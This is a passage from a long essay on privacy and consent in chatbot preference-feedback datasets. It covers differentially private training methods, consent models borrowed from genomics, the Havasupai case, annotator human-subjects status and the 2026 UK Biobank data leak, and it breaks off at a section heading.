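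The noise would still make some attacks harder. With 27% of the labels flipped, the attacker in the earlier hypothetical calculation would need about 300 shared comparisons instead of 55. But this protects only against that kind of attack, whereas differential privacy is meant to protect against any attack.

To give her a total budget of 1, the owner would have to give each label a budget of 1/67. The flip probability would then be 49.6%, making the published labels almost random. The table shows how much error the noise would add to a single average over all 233,319 comparisons, assuming for simplicity that nobody made more than 67.

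| What the owner does | Whom a budget of 1 covers | Typical error added |
|---|---|---|
| Flips labels before publishing them | One label | 0.2 percentage points |
| Flips labels before publishing them | A person with 67 labels | 14 percentage points |
| Keeps the true labels and adds noise to the average | A person with 67 labels | 0.04 percentage points |

The last row is much better because 67 labels can move the overall average by only 0.03 percentage points, which a little noise can hide. Someone must hold the raw data to add noise this way, an arrangement that *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) calls the central model. In the local model, which *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies to preference training, a program randomises each preference before disclosure, so contributors don't need to trust the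 collector.

Central noise works less well for small groups. If 20 people from one country answer a yes-or-no question, one person can change the result by 5 percentage points, and hiding that person's answer at a budget of 1 adds a typical error of about 7 points. Each published figure also uses up some of the budget, so an owner who wanted to publish 100 averages within a total of 1 would have to add 100 times as much noise to each as to a single average published alone.

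### Training a model privately

Researchers can also add the noise during training and release only the finished model. The standard method limits how far each example can move the model, then adds noise to every parameter. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on HH with a 3-billion-parameter model and a very loose privacy budget of 16. The trained model ranked 55% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long.

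The paper's own method, PrivDPO, adds noise to the training step in only one direction, because reversing a label in DPO changes the step only in that direction. Anyone can work out the direction from the text. At ε = 1, PrivDPO pushes the model somewhat too hard towards the chosen answer 73% of the time and pushes it the other way the rest of the time, and these errors cancel on average. On HH, this gave 63.6% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for ordinary DPO and 60.3% for training on flipped labels.

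Jiang and colleagues also had an attacker guess which answer the contributor had preferred. Ordinary DPO gave the attacker an extra advantage of 7–10 percentage points on pairs from the training data, and PrivDPO at ε = 0.5 reduced this to below 1 point. Answer quality was noticeably lower at that stricter privacy budget, since a judge model preferred PrivDPO's answers to ordinary DPO's in only 40–49% of comparisons on HH.

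PrivDPO suits data in which the messages are public and only the choice is private, so it would not protect Dana, whose illness is in the message. Cho and Sun's method protects the message, both answers and the label together. They add noise only while training the reward model. They then use that model to pick the best of several answers from a public chatbot, which uses no more of the privacy budget. On HH, their reward model ranked 58.9% of unseen pairs correctly at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Rival methods scored 52–53%, but Cho and Sun evaluated those differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

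Neither result protects everything one person contributed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tried to protect all of a person's labels, using 1,800 users with 50 labels each. They first show that randomised response becomes less accurate as each person contributes more, because every label needs more noise. Their alternative averages the training signal from each user and adds noise to the combined result. With a privacy budget of 8, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to those of a model without preference training 63% of the time. With a budget of 3, the figure was 39%, so the private training had made the model worse. Even the budget of 8 gives a weak formal guarantee, because it allows one user's labels to change the probability of a given outcome by a factor of almost 3,000.

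The method of Zhang, Lei and colleagues also requires a record of which annotator gave each label, so outsiders could not apply it to HH, which has no annotator IDs. Before adding noise, the method tends to discard annotators whose training signal differs greatly from everyone else's. This keeps the noise small, but it could remove people with unusual tastes along with careless ones.

### Synthetic data and federated training

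An owner could train a model on the real records and publish synthetic records that it generates. Researchers can use these to write and test their code before they apply for the real data. Synthetic records can still expose private information because the generator may reproduce records it was trained on, and Xin and colleagues include synthetic text in their warning about a false sense of privacy. An owner can train the generator with differential privacy, but Jiang and colleagues note that one such method for alignment data covers only specific instruction-following tasks. Researchers also need to check findings from synthetic records against real ones, because the generator may have missed or exaggerated a pattern.

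In federated training, each holder keeps its own records, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator, which averages them. These changes can still reveal labels. Jiang and colleagues' analysis implies that a coordinator who knows the message and both answers can tell which answer the contributor preferred from a change computed on a single comparison. Holders can prevent this by adding noise or by using secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the total of the changes. Cho and Sun list federated coordination as a direction for future work on private preference training.

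Researchers who never see the records cannot notice anything unexpected in them. Yeh and Li, for example, had to read the flagged items to see that the problem was often in the messages. A secure platform would have let them read those items, but federated training alone would not.

### What disagreement research loses

The earlier example of long and short answers shows how noise affects the study of disagreement. Two choices by the same person match 58% of the time if the short choices are mistakes, and 100% of the time if people have fixed tastes. Randomised response at ε = 1 changes these figures to 52% and 61%, shrinking the gap from 42 percentage points to 9, which researchers could still detect in a large dataset. If the owner protects all 67 of a person's labels with a total budget of 1, the gap is about 0.002 percentage points, too small to detect in any existing feedback dataset.

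An owner who keeps the true labels could calculate the match rate and publish it with very little noise. This suits researchers who know their question in advance and need only a figure for the whole group. It does not help those who want to model one contributor's tastes, as Movva and colleagues did, or to find a small group that nobody thought to ask about. If only one contributor holds a view, a strong privacy guarantee for that person requires the release to look almost the same whether or not the view is in the data, so researchers who want to study that view need access to the original records.

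## What contributors consent to

Contributors may reasonably accept the risk that remains after redaction and added noise, but only if someone explains it and lets them refuse. Geneticists have argued for decades about how to do this, because researchers can use a stored DNA sample to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the donor gave it.

### Four kinds of consent in genomics

The examples in the last column are invented.

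| Consent | What a DNA donor agrees to | A version for chatbot feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One named study | "We will use your choices to train the model in this study" |
| Broad | Unspecified future research within stated limits | "Researchers whom our committee approves may use your choices to study AI" |
| Tiered | Only the kinds of research or user that the donor selects | Separate boxes for universities, companies and public release |
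| Dynamic | Choices that the donor can change later, usually online | A web page that lists each new project, with a switch beside it |

*Dynamic consent* (2024) recounts that specific consent, the traditional standard, became impractical once biobanks could store samples for years and supply them to researchers worldwide. Many biobanks adopted broad consent instead, including all the Japanese ones in *Navigating tensions between scientific advancement and ethical practice in biobanking* (2026). *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices* (2025) distinguishes broad consent from blanket consent, under which people contribute their data without restrictions. Contributing to a feedback dataset that anyone may download for almost any purpose is close to giving blanket consent, even if the dataset's creators describe its purpose as research.

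*Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) defends broad consent by arguing that people often let someone else decide for them without losing their freedom. A diner who asks a friend to order for her needs to know how the friend will choose, but not what is in every dish. Similarly, a donor can leave later decisions to a biobank if she knows how it will choose studies, by what values and for what purpose. Asking her about every study could leave her less informed, because people who receive too many requests may start agreeing without reading them.

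This is a good defence of a biobank whose committee rejects some applicants, but not of a file that anyone can download, because then nobody decides on the contributor's behalf who can use the data.

Critics of broad consent reply that people cannot give informed consent to studies they know nothing about. The risk can also change after they sign. *Navigating data sharing in research* (Lewis, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened in eMERGE-IV, a network of ten American sites that combines DNA with medical records. During the study, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and new laws restricted medical care for transgender people. A code in a medical record that had been private might now support legal action against the patient. The researchers decided not to collect codes for elective abortion, gender transition or suspected child abuse. PRISM's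 contributors could face a similar change, since they discussed abortion, religion and immigration while living in 38 countries.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that somebody must keep protecting participants after they sign, and Sheehan and colleagues' defence also depends on this. The two sides disagree mainly about how much participants themselves should decide.

Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, offer rare evidence from people's actual choices. They studied 18,212 people in an Australian project that screened couples for the risk of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Participants could answer ten questions about later uses of their data, and 23.5% did. The rest gave broad consent on another page. Of those who answered, about 78% would share with universities, 59% with governments and 34%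 with companies, and 57.5% wanted to be notified every time their data was shared.

The other 76.5% did not necessarily prefer broad consent. Among users of the main website who made no choices, 91% had never opened the page with the questions. When the questions were a step in signing up, 75 of 86 people answered them, as did all 132 people who signed up alongside a member of staff. These 132 people said yes about as often as everyone else who answered (69% versus 66%), so the people who sought out the questions were probably not unusually cautious.

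There is less evidence that people need to keep changing their answers. Only 6.7% of the website users who had made choices later changed them, and about 60% of the changes came within an hour. But people may change their minds and not bother to log in. According to *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data* (2026), when interviewers asked participants in one American biobank whether relatives could have access to their samples after their death, 40% gave a different answer than they had when they joined.

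Dynamic consent also costs money, and withdrawals disrupt research. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (2025), a working group declined to recommend it for wide use, partly because its members expected researchers to avoid any samples collected under it. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025) proposes a compromise in which patients give broad consent, receive regular updates on the studies using their data, and can withdraw from some or all of them.

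Collectors of feedback data could easily ask contributors a few tiered questions at sign-up. The most important is whether they agree to commercial use, since companies are among the main users of feedback data and two-thirds of the Australians who answered did not agree to it. People may feel less protective of their opinions about a chatbot than of their DNA, but collectors could find out by asking them.

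### The Havasupai case

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 one of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, for help with the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Martin approached a geneticist, Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested, though he did not rule it out, and she soon applied for and received a grant to study schizophrenia among them. This account comes from the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), in which the judges had to view the facts in the light most favourable to the tribe.

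More than 200 people gave blood between 1990 and 1992. The consent form said the research would "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to a New York Times report that appears in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). Markow said she had kept the form simple because English was a second language for many donors. Floranda Uqualla, who recruited some of them, remembered telling people their blood might lead to a cure for diabetes.

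The diabetes research soon stalled. Markow reported in 1991 that members' genes varied too little to show that their diabetes was genetic. Researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using the blood and published papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, learned of this in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation and asked whether he had permission to use the blood. The tribe banished the university's employees from its reservation. An investigation then found about two dozen articles based on the samples. Markow maintained that the donors had agreed to wider genetic studies and that she had been "doing good science".

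The tribe and 52 of its members sued in 2004. A federal judge dismissed the members' claims over informed consent, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009). Other claims, including negligence, returned to the state courts, which spent several years deciding whether the tribe and its members had properly explained how much money they wanted. The appeal court revived the lawsuits in 2008. By April 2010 the university had spent $1.7 million fighting them. That month its governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, or about $17,000 each, and to return the blood. It also promised scholarships and help in finding money for projects such as a clinic.

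No court decided whether the consent form covered the later studies. Mello and Wolf (2010) wrote in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left a "bedeviling question" open. Read literally, the form probably covers schizophrenia, and perhaps inbreeding, which can make people more susceptible to disease. It does not cover ancient migration, which is not a disorder. In any case, the donors had agreed after conversations about diabetes, and the researchers knew this. The case is strong evidence against vague wording when no independent body decides what it covers. It is weaker evidence against the kind of broad consent that Sheehan and colleagues defend, in which donors know how later decisions will be made.

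### Harm to people nobody names

Removing every name from the Havasupai samples would not have prevented most of the harm. The migration papers contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon. Edmond Tilousi, the tribe's vice chairman, said this origin was the basis of the tribe's sovereign rights, and some members feared that the research could threaten their claim to the land. The findings on inbreeding and schizophrenia could stigmatise any member, including the hundreds who had given no blood. Some of the donors' lawyers wrote that their clients had become afraid to go to the health clinic. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* (2011) explains that this kind of harm can arise whenever samples keep a group label.

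Many feedback datasets have group labels too. Suppose a researcher finds that PRISM's contributors from a small religious minority gave high scores to hostile answers about gay people. The finding might rest on four people, but readers could hold it against everyone of that faith. This could happen even if the four contributors could not be identified, and their consent could not cover the faith's other members.

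The Havasupai have a tribal council that could have spoken for the group, but people who share a religion, an age band or a country of birth usually have no equivalent. As a partial substitute, the eMERGE-IV researchers asked anyone proposing a study to tick a box if it might stigmatise people. A steering committee then reviewed the proposal and could consult outside experts, including community members. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that this protection ends once the data moves to a central repository. It could not apply to an open download, because users do not have to submit a proposal.

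### What collectors told feedback contributors

Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval for PRISM from the University of Oxford and showed every participant a detailed consent form. Participants learned that the researchers would store their answers under a numeric ID and release them publicly, and that their demographic details and written answers could identify them.

The risk might have surprised participants, because the consent form compared it to that of using a service such as ChatGPT. An ordinary ChatGPT user does not expect to see her conversations published next to her age, religion and country. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that a risk of deanonymisation remains, but they did not state this plainly in the form. They also promised participants a "PII-checked" release, meaning one checked for personally identifiable information. The software they used looked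 for phone numbers and email addresses, so it could not have detected a rare combination of workplace, illness and religion that could identify someone. It flagged 167 passages written by participants, and the researchers found nothing identifying in any of them.

The form also described the use of the data as research. The published terms let people use the dataset to develop AI systems, and the licence for participants' own words permits commercial use. Someone who agreed to help "other researchers" may not have expected to help a company build a product.

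PRISM's participants could withdraw their data for 14 days after submitting it. Collection ended on 22 December 2023, so the last withdrawal period ended in early January 2024, before the dataset became public later that year. Withdrawing within the 14 days would have removed the data completely, since no outsider had a copy, but participants had to decide before they could see the published dataset or learn how people would use it.

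Kirk and colleagues also offer to remove a person's records after publication, within 30 days of verifying who is asking. This only changes the copy they control, so anyone who downloaded the file earlier still has the records, and Kirk and colleagues have no list of downloaders to contact. Models already trained on the data do not change either. Late removal can also draw attention to the person who asked for it, because someone with the old file could compare it with the new one and see which records are missing. The offer is still worthwhile, since people who download the file later won't get the removed records.

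Li's re-identification of Anthropic interviews led to a more direct dispute about consent. The day after Anthropic released the transcripts, Li told the company about the matches and asked it to take the transcripts down and seek consent again. Anthropic responded that participants had consented and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A company spokesperson, quoted in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, added that Anthropic had not attributed any response to an individual.

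Li objects that participants could reasonably have thought the release was anonymous. In the script for the general workforce, the AI interviewer assured people that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Her matches all came from the scientists' interviews, so the people she identified may not have received the same assurance. Anthropic has not published the full consent process, which makes it hard to judge what either group understood.

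Anthropic has a good answer to complaints that the transcripts are public, but a weaker one to complaints about re-identification. A participant can agree to the publication of an unnamed interview without agreeing to be identified by strangers, and many people would take the interviewer's assurance as a promise of anonymity. The advice to leave out identifying details was also hard to follow, because the interviewer asked scientists about their projects and asked follow-up questions. By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description to say that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts, but had taken no further action.

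WildChat offered users a free chatbot in exchange for permission to publish their chats. The terms were clear, but users agreed to them before they knew what they would later type. Someone who signed up to ask for a recipe could return months later to ask about a divorce. A reminder before each conversation, or the option to exclude it afterwards, would have tied consent more closely to what users were disclosing.

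The ShareGPT collection has a much weaker basis in consent, because people who shared chats through its browser extension may not have expected publication. Zhang, Yao and colleagues call the episode a data leak, but many developers have trained models on the collection. Zhang, Yao and colleagues defended their own use of it by comparing it to research on leaked passwords, and avoided quoting any conversation word for word. That defence suits a study of privacy risks much better than chatbot training, because chatbot developers could use conversations from people who had agreed.

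### Whether paid annotators are research subjects

In the United States, the main rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply to institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow the rules. A company that pays for its own data collection may therefore not be covered. Where the rules apply, a person is a human subject if researchers obtain information about her by interacting with her and then use, study or analyse it, or if they use private information that identifies her. An ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must then consider the research.

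*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) argues that most people who label training data are not human subjects, because the information they provide is not about themselves. A crowdworker who marks the verbs in a sentence, for example, provides information about the sentence. Researchers often do this work themselves without being considered subjects of their own experiments, so a crowdworker who does the same job should count as extra staff. If providing information were enough to make someone a human subject, every member of a research team would be one, since colleagues constantly exchange information.

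This reasoning fits factual labels better than preferences. A researcher could replace a crowdworker who checks arithmetic, but not the invented PRISM contributor, a Malawian widow in Estonia, because the collector wants to know what she in particular thinks. Value elicitation data is clearly about the contributor. An ordinary preference label can be about the answers or the contributor, depending on how it is used. A developer who trains a reward model on such labels treats them as information about the answers. Movva and colleagues treated them as information about the contributors when they used annotator IDs to estimate each person's tastes.

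A dataset can therefore avoid review at every stage. One team collects labels to train a model and publishes them with anonymous worker codes. Another team, which never dealt with the crowdworkers, uses the codes to study those workers. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the two projects may not need IRB review, although a single project that did both would. They cite researchers who trained models on published datasets to predict which crowdworker had written each passage. One team could also avoid review by splitting its work into two applications.

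Kaushik and colleagues would narrow this loophole by adding "releases" to the Common Rule's "uses, studies, or analyzes". A team that planned to publish data from which others could learn about the crowdworkers would then need approval before collecting it. This change is sensible because the review would happen while there is still time to improve the consent form and the working conditions. It would not affect companies outside the Common Rule.

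If annotators are human subjects, research that collects their data will often qualify for an exemption from full review, but an IRB has to confirm it. One ground for exemption is that the recorded data don't readily reveal who the participants are. AI agents have made that harder to claim for conversations and interviews. Researchers seldom seem to ask an IRB. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers from leading language-technology conferences, of which only 14 mentioned IRB approval or exemption.

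If annotators are not human subjects, the Common Rule does not require their informed consent or a review of the task, even when the task involves writing abuse or describing crimes. Kaushik and colleagues say that rules on employment and workplace safety should protect them instead. Those rules are the right way to address low pay and distressing work, but they are less suited to the publication of a worker's words, which can harm her long after the job ends. Crowdwork platforms also commonly treat workers as self-employed, which leaves them with fewer protections. A collector should therefore ask annotators for informed consent to publication, whether or not they legally count as human subjects.

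### People who never agreed

Geneticists usually ask only the donor for consent, although a finding about a hereditary disease may also affect the donor's family, as *Informed consent, genomic research and mental health* (2022) notes. Asking every relative would be impractical and would let any of them block the donor's choice. A donor also cannot share her genetic data without sharing information about her relatives.

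Chatbot users can often leave out details about other people, but many don't. In the ShareGPT conversations, Zhang, Yao and colleagues found that a lawyer had pasted in client information to get help with an opening statement, and that another user had described a friend as "the worst thing in my life". A third user, who wanted help analysing messages from patients, had replaced each name with a placeholder. Before contributors start, a collector could ask them all to replace names this way, and then remind them when software detects a name.

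The Common Rule could produce an odd result if a university team collected the invented message about Dana, who is hiding her multiple sclerosis from her employer. On the reading that Kaushik and colleagues favour, the sister who wrote the message and chose an answer may not be a human subject. Dana may be one, because the team would have obtained private information that could identify her. Yet the team would have no contact with Dana and might not notice that she was in the data.

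Kirk and colleagues offer to delete records for any individual included in PRISM, so the offer could cover people whom participants mentioned. But these people would first have to discover that they were in the dataset, so collectors cannot rely on them to complain. Collectors who want to publish conversations openly need to search for mentions of third parties first, and remove the details or the whole conversation when someone would be recognisable.

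### What an adequate consent would state

The wording below is for a feedback dataset that anyone can download. A collector who restricts access would change the first two rows and explain who approves new uses.

| What the contributor needs to know | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Who can see the data | "Anyone will be able to download your messages, choices and reasons." |
| Who controls later uses | "Nobody will check what people do with the data before they download it." |
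| What links the records | "One code will connect everything you write to your age, country and other answers." |
| Re-identification by future AI | "We will remove names, but someone may still work out who you are. AI can already do this for some people, and future AI may do it for more." |
| Commercial training | "Companies may use your words and choices to train AI products that they sell." |
| Findings about groups | "Researchers may publish findings about people of your religion, nationality or background, including findings you dislike." |
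| Withdrawal | "Until 1 March we can remove your data completely. After that we can delete our own copy, but not other people's copies or models trained on them." |
| Other people | "Please leave out anything that could identify someone who has not agreed to take part." |
| Refusal | "We will pay you the same amount if you do not want us to publish your data." |

Publication and commercial training should have separate boxes, since a contributor might accept one but not the other.

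Clear wording won't help people who don't read it, and Lewis and colleagues report overwhelming evidence that participants understand consent forms poorly. A collector could test its form on a few dozen people by asking them afterwards whether a stranger might identify them and whether a company could use their answers. It should also ask again for permission to publish after the task, when contributors know what they have revealed. Showing them the exact record it plans to release would let someone like contributor 0412 delete the remark about her diagnosis and her boss.

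## Controlled access and how it fails

Under controlled access, contributors rely on someone else to check who receives their data and how it is used. Genomic repositories do this with forms, committees and contracts. UK Biobank, which holds health records and DNA from 500,000 British volunteers, runs one of the largest such systems. In April 2026, it learned that people had bypassed its controls.

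### One application from start to finish

Suppose a university team wants to study whether people with certain genetic variants sleep badly and later develop diabetes. Most of the steps below come from a report by UK Biobank's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026).

The university must first show a track record of legitimate health research and operate from a country that is not under UK, US or EU sanctions. Each researcher must belong to a recognised research organisation, and staff check their backgrounds.

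The team then describes its project, explains why the research concerns health and serves the public, and lists the data it needs. It also agrees to publish its findings and return its results for others to use. According to *UK Biobank*, Yale School of Public Health's guide for applicants, the scientific staff pass unusual or contentious applications to an access sub-committee, which can decline them and suggest changes.

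Someone must also compare the purpose with what participants agreed to. UK Biobank's participants all consented to health-related research in the public interest, so one rule covers everyone. An archive such as dbGaP holds many studies with different consent forms, and reading every form for every application would be slow. The Data Use Ontology, a standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, replaces the wording of each form with codes that a program can read. These are some of them:

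| Code | What it means |
|---|---|
| GRU | Any general research |
| HMB | Health, medical or biomedical research, but not the study of ancestry |
| DS | Research on a named disease |
| NCU | An added condition: non-commercial use only |
| IRB | An added condition: the applicant needs ethics approval |

A program could match the invented project to data coded HMB or DS for diabetes, and would flag it for data coded DS for asthma. If the Havasupai samples had been coded DS for diabetes, a request to study schizophrenia would have failed. But someone has to choose the code, and the university could have read its form's phrase "behavioral/medical disorders" as HMB. The program would then have approved the schizophrenia research. Coding makes an interpretation of consent quick to apply, but it doesn't check whether that interpretation is correct.

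Feedback datasets would need their own codes, such as "evaluation only", "no commercial training" or "no research on individual contributors". Collectors could easily assign them if the consent form had offered contributors the same choices.

Once UK Biobank approves the project, the university signs a standard, non-negotiable three-year contract. It limits the team to the approved research, forbids it to sell the data or pass it on, and requires it to delete any copies when the contract ends. After signing, the team may download the data or, more often now, analyse it in a trusted research environment, a secure platform from which users can export only results.

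Exports from such a platform ideally pass through an airlock, a check on each file before it leaves. Under Genomics England's *Airlock rules*, for a British platform that holds whole genomes, reviewers consider whether a file's content and size suit its intended use, whether the user's project covers it, and whether it could identify someone when combined with files the user took out earlier. Genomics England (2025) quotes its promise to participants that researchers "can only take away the answers to their questions".

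Every year the university must report on the project and confirm who has access. UK Biobank's staff compare the team's publications with the approved purpose and check that the authors include the registered researchers. They can suspend an institution that breaks the rules, and the contract lets them audit whether it has deleted the data.

Measured approval times are scarce, but a committee can be quick, at least for a small set of similar studies. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* (Ramos et al., 2013) reports on the committee for one early group of dbGaP studies. The committee approved 749 of 945 requests (79%) through 2011, and its median time from receipt to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. Those times exclude the applicants' preparation and any delay in their own university's legal office. The committee also recorded eight breaches of the terms, none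 of which exposed a participant's identity.

### How the data left the platform

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. UK Biobank found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered summary statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer individual records without names.

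One seller advertised diagnoses and other records for all 500,000 UK Biobank participants. Staff at UK Biobank posed as a buyer and received screenshots of part of the data. Every approved project receives its own set of participant codes, according to a tender document on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site. The codes in the screenshots led staff to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. Its lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered it for sale. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of another listing, saying that a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.

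In the remaining case, the listing showed participant codes issued to Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that the Beijing hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, run by a hospital in Shanghai, and nobody has yet explained the discrepancy.

Early statements said the data had been made available to researchers at three institutions. The institutions did have access, but in two of the cases the person who exported the data had apparently never been approved, and UK Biobank's background checks could not catch people who never applied. These accounts come from the hospitals, where a lead researcher would have reason to blame a junior colleague, and the oversight committee acknowledges that UK Biobank had little chance to verify them.

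A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract from one seller, and the Beijing hospital obtained a dataset from another, so the sellers were able and willing to hand over data. UK Biobank believes the sellers sold nothing, but anyone who received a copy before April would have had little reason to report it.

All three exports relied on the same gap. Until 2024, most researchers could download individual records. In August 2024, UK Biobank finished marking the files it supplied as non-downloadable, but researchers still had to take their results away to publish them. A user could open a protected table, alter it, save it as a new file and download that file as a result. The platform had no airlock to inspect the file before it left. Training told researchers not to do this, and the company that ran the platform looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened.

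UK Biobank already knew that its platform lacked an output check. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep records from family doctors off the platform until there was one. It kept the platform open for other data while it planned an automated check, because it estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. At an assumed £50,000 each, that would have been about £4 million a year, a large expense for a charity. But the suspension also did harm, much of it to researchers.

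### The investigation and the planned export check

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and wrote to 28,582 researchers. The closure stopped analyses already running, and researchers complained of missed thesis and conference deadlines. UK Biobank also banned the institutions it had linked to the three listings. The UK's data protection regulator opened a separate criminal enquiry into whether somebody outside UK Biobank had committed an offence.

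UK Biobank first planned to reopen with a strict limit on the size of exported files, which would not have stopped researchers from exporting data on individual participants. A file with 20 characters on each of 500,000 people, enough for a code, an age, a sex and a diagnosis, takes up only 10 megabytes. A table of ordinary results for 10 million genetic variants, at 50 characters each, takes up 500 megabytes. Any limit that allowed the table of results would also allow the file on individuals.

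The oversight committee reported in June and made nine recommendations, all of which UK Biobank accepted. They include an airlock, a dedicated security team, a review of how UK Biobank approves researchers, and outside research on re-identification by new AI models. The plans for reopening changed several times:

| Statement | Reopening | Automated export check |
|---|---|---|
| Collins, in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* (April) | After a limit on file sizes | Around the end of 2026 |
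| Oversight committee (June) | Only with a manual or automated check | Early 2027, though a more detailed schedule says April to June |
| Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP* | In phases from September, at first with no downloads | By early 2027, after a manual check with limited capacity |

A later message from Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, extends every project by six months and limits access to institutions that have met their obligations on training, annual reports and deletion. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* also requires that outside experts vouch for the platform's security and that the bodies supplying health records approve. In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could return.

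On 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen in stages, with fuller vetting of researchers and institutions, closer monitoring and stronger penalties. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites users to a session on 16 December about the staged reopening and what they can take off the platform. The automated check was still only planned in early December. The committee's schedule also depends on an AI system that can distinguish a table of results from a disguised table of individual participants' records. UK Biobank describes the system as the first of its kind.

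New research has slowed as well. UK Biobank does not expect to add any data until the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

An airlock will not affect copies that researchers already hold. Between 2012 and 2024, more than 4,000 projects downloaded individual records. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted theirs, and about 200 received exemptions that let them keep downloading after the rules changed. Researchers have also published records by accident, typically by posting their analysis code online with the data still attached. A signed confirmation of deletion helps, but it does not prove that nobody kept a copy on a laptop.

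By 22 May, only 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. An earlier press report about Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to 166 withdrawals. These low numbers may show that participants accept some risk, but withdrawing could not retrieve anything already copied. People were angriest about hearing of the listings from the news first, since UK Biobank took two weeks to finish sending its emails and letters.

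### Oversight after approval

medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again*, by a British group that campaigns on medical privacy, calls the investigation neither comprehensive nor forensic. The committee interviewed seven executives and two participants in one day and spoke to no other staff. UK Biobank's own lawyer was its secretary. The chair of the committee that oversees access to the data was also one of the five members, so he was helping to review a process that he was partly responsible for.

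medConfidential also complains that the investigation left out more than 500 other occasions on which participants' data had appeared online. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* (2026) had put UK Biobank's own admission at "dozens". The oversight committee does discuss accidental postings and recommends removing the old downloads that cause them, but it doesn't count the postings or say which institutions were responsible. On this point the criticism is fair, because outsiders cannot judge how often a system fails if its owner reports only the failure that reached the news.

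The group is also right about how UK Biobank described its safeguards. UK Biobank says it follows the Five Safes, a common British framework that covers data, projects, people, settings and outputs. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes "safe settings" as highly secure computing environments and "safe outputs" as the use of an airlock. UK Biobank instead counted a contract as a safe setting and its review of researchers' publications as safe outputs. That review comes months after the data has left, and somebody who sells the data may never publish anything.

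Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that the problem is more general, because data governance has concentrated on the decision to grant access. They want oversight to continue for as long as anyone uses the data. They say data holders should keep usage logs, check exports, review projects according to risk and be able to suspend access during an investigation. They also want funders to require a plan for later uses, and they suggest letting the public see who has access and why.

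They also warn that if any secure platform is slow or awkward, researchers may save local copies or send files informally, which creates the risk the platform was meant to remove. Low-risk work should therefore get a quick review, leaving staff more time for risky uses such as linking identifiable records or training models. Nature's *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026) goes further and calls for an international agreement with real-time audits and sanctions. It concedes that even a system in which the data never moves cannot fully stop misuse by authorised users.

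The UK government published its own rules on 2 July. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how government-funded holders of genomic data should decide on access, which security requirements apply, and what to consider when an application comes from abroad. In *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the Health Research Authority welcomes the guidance's emphasis on secure platforms, controls on international access and the Five Safes.

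There is a reasonable case for extra care with foreign applicants, because UK Biobank had to rely on what the Chinese hospitals told it and could do little beyond banning them. But a British postgraduate could have borrowed a colleague's login just as easily. The minister who announced the leak to Parliament also said Yale University had broken the rules, according to medConfidential. An export check would have addressed the leak wherever it began. Inoue and Viberg Johansson oppose blanket rules that keep data inside one country, because these would also block responsible research.

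### How feedback datasets are gated now

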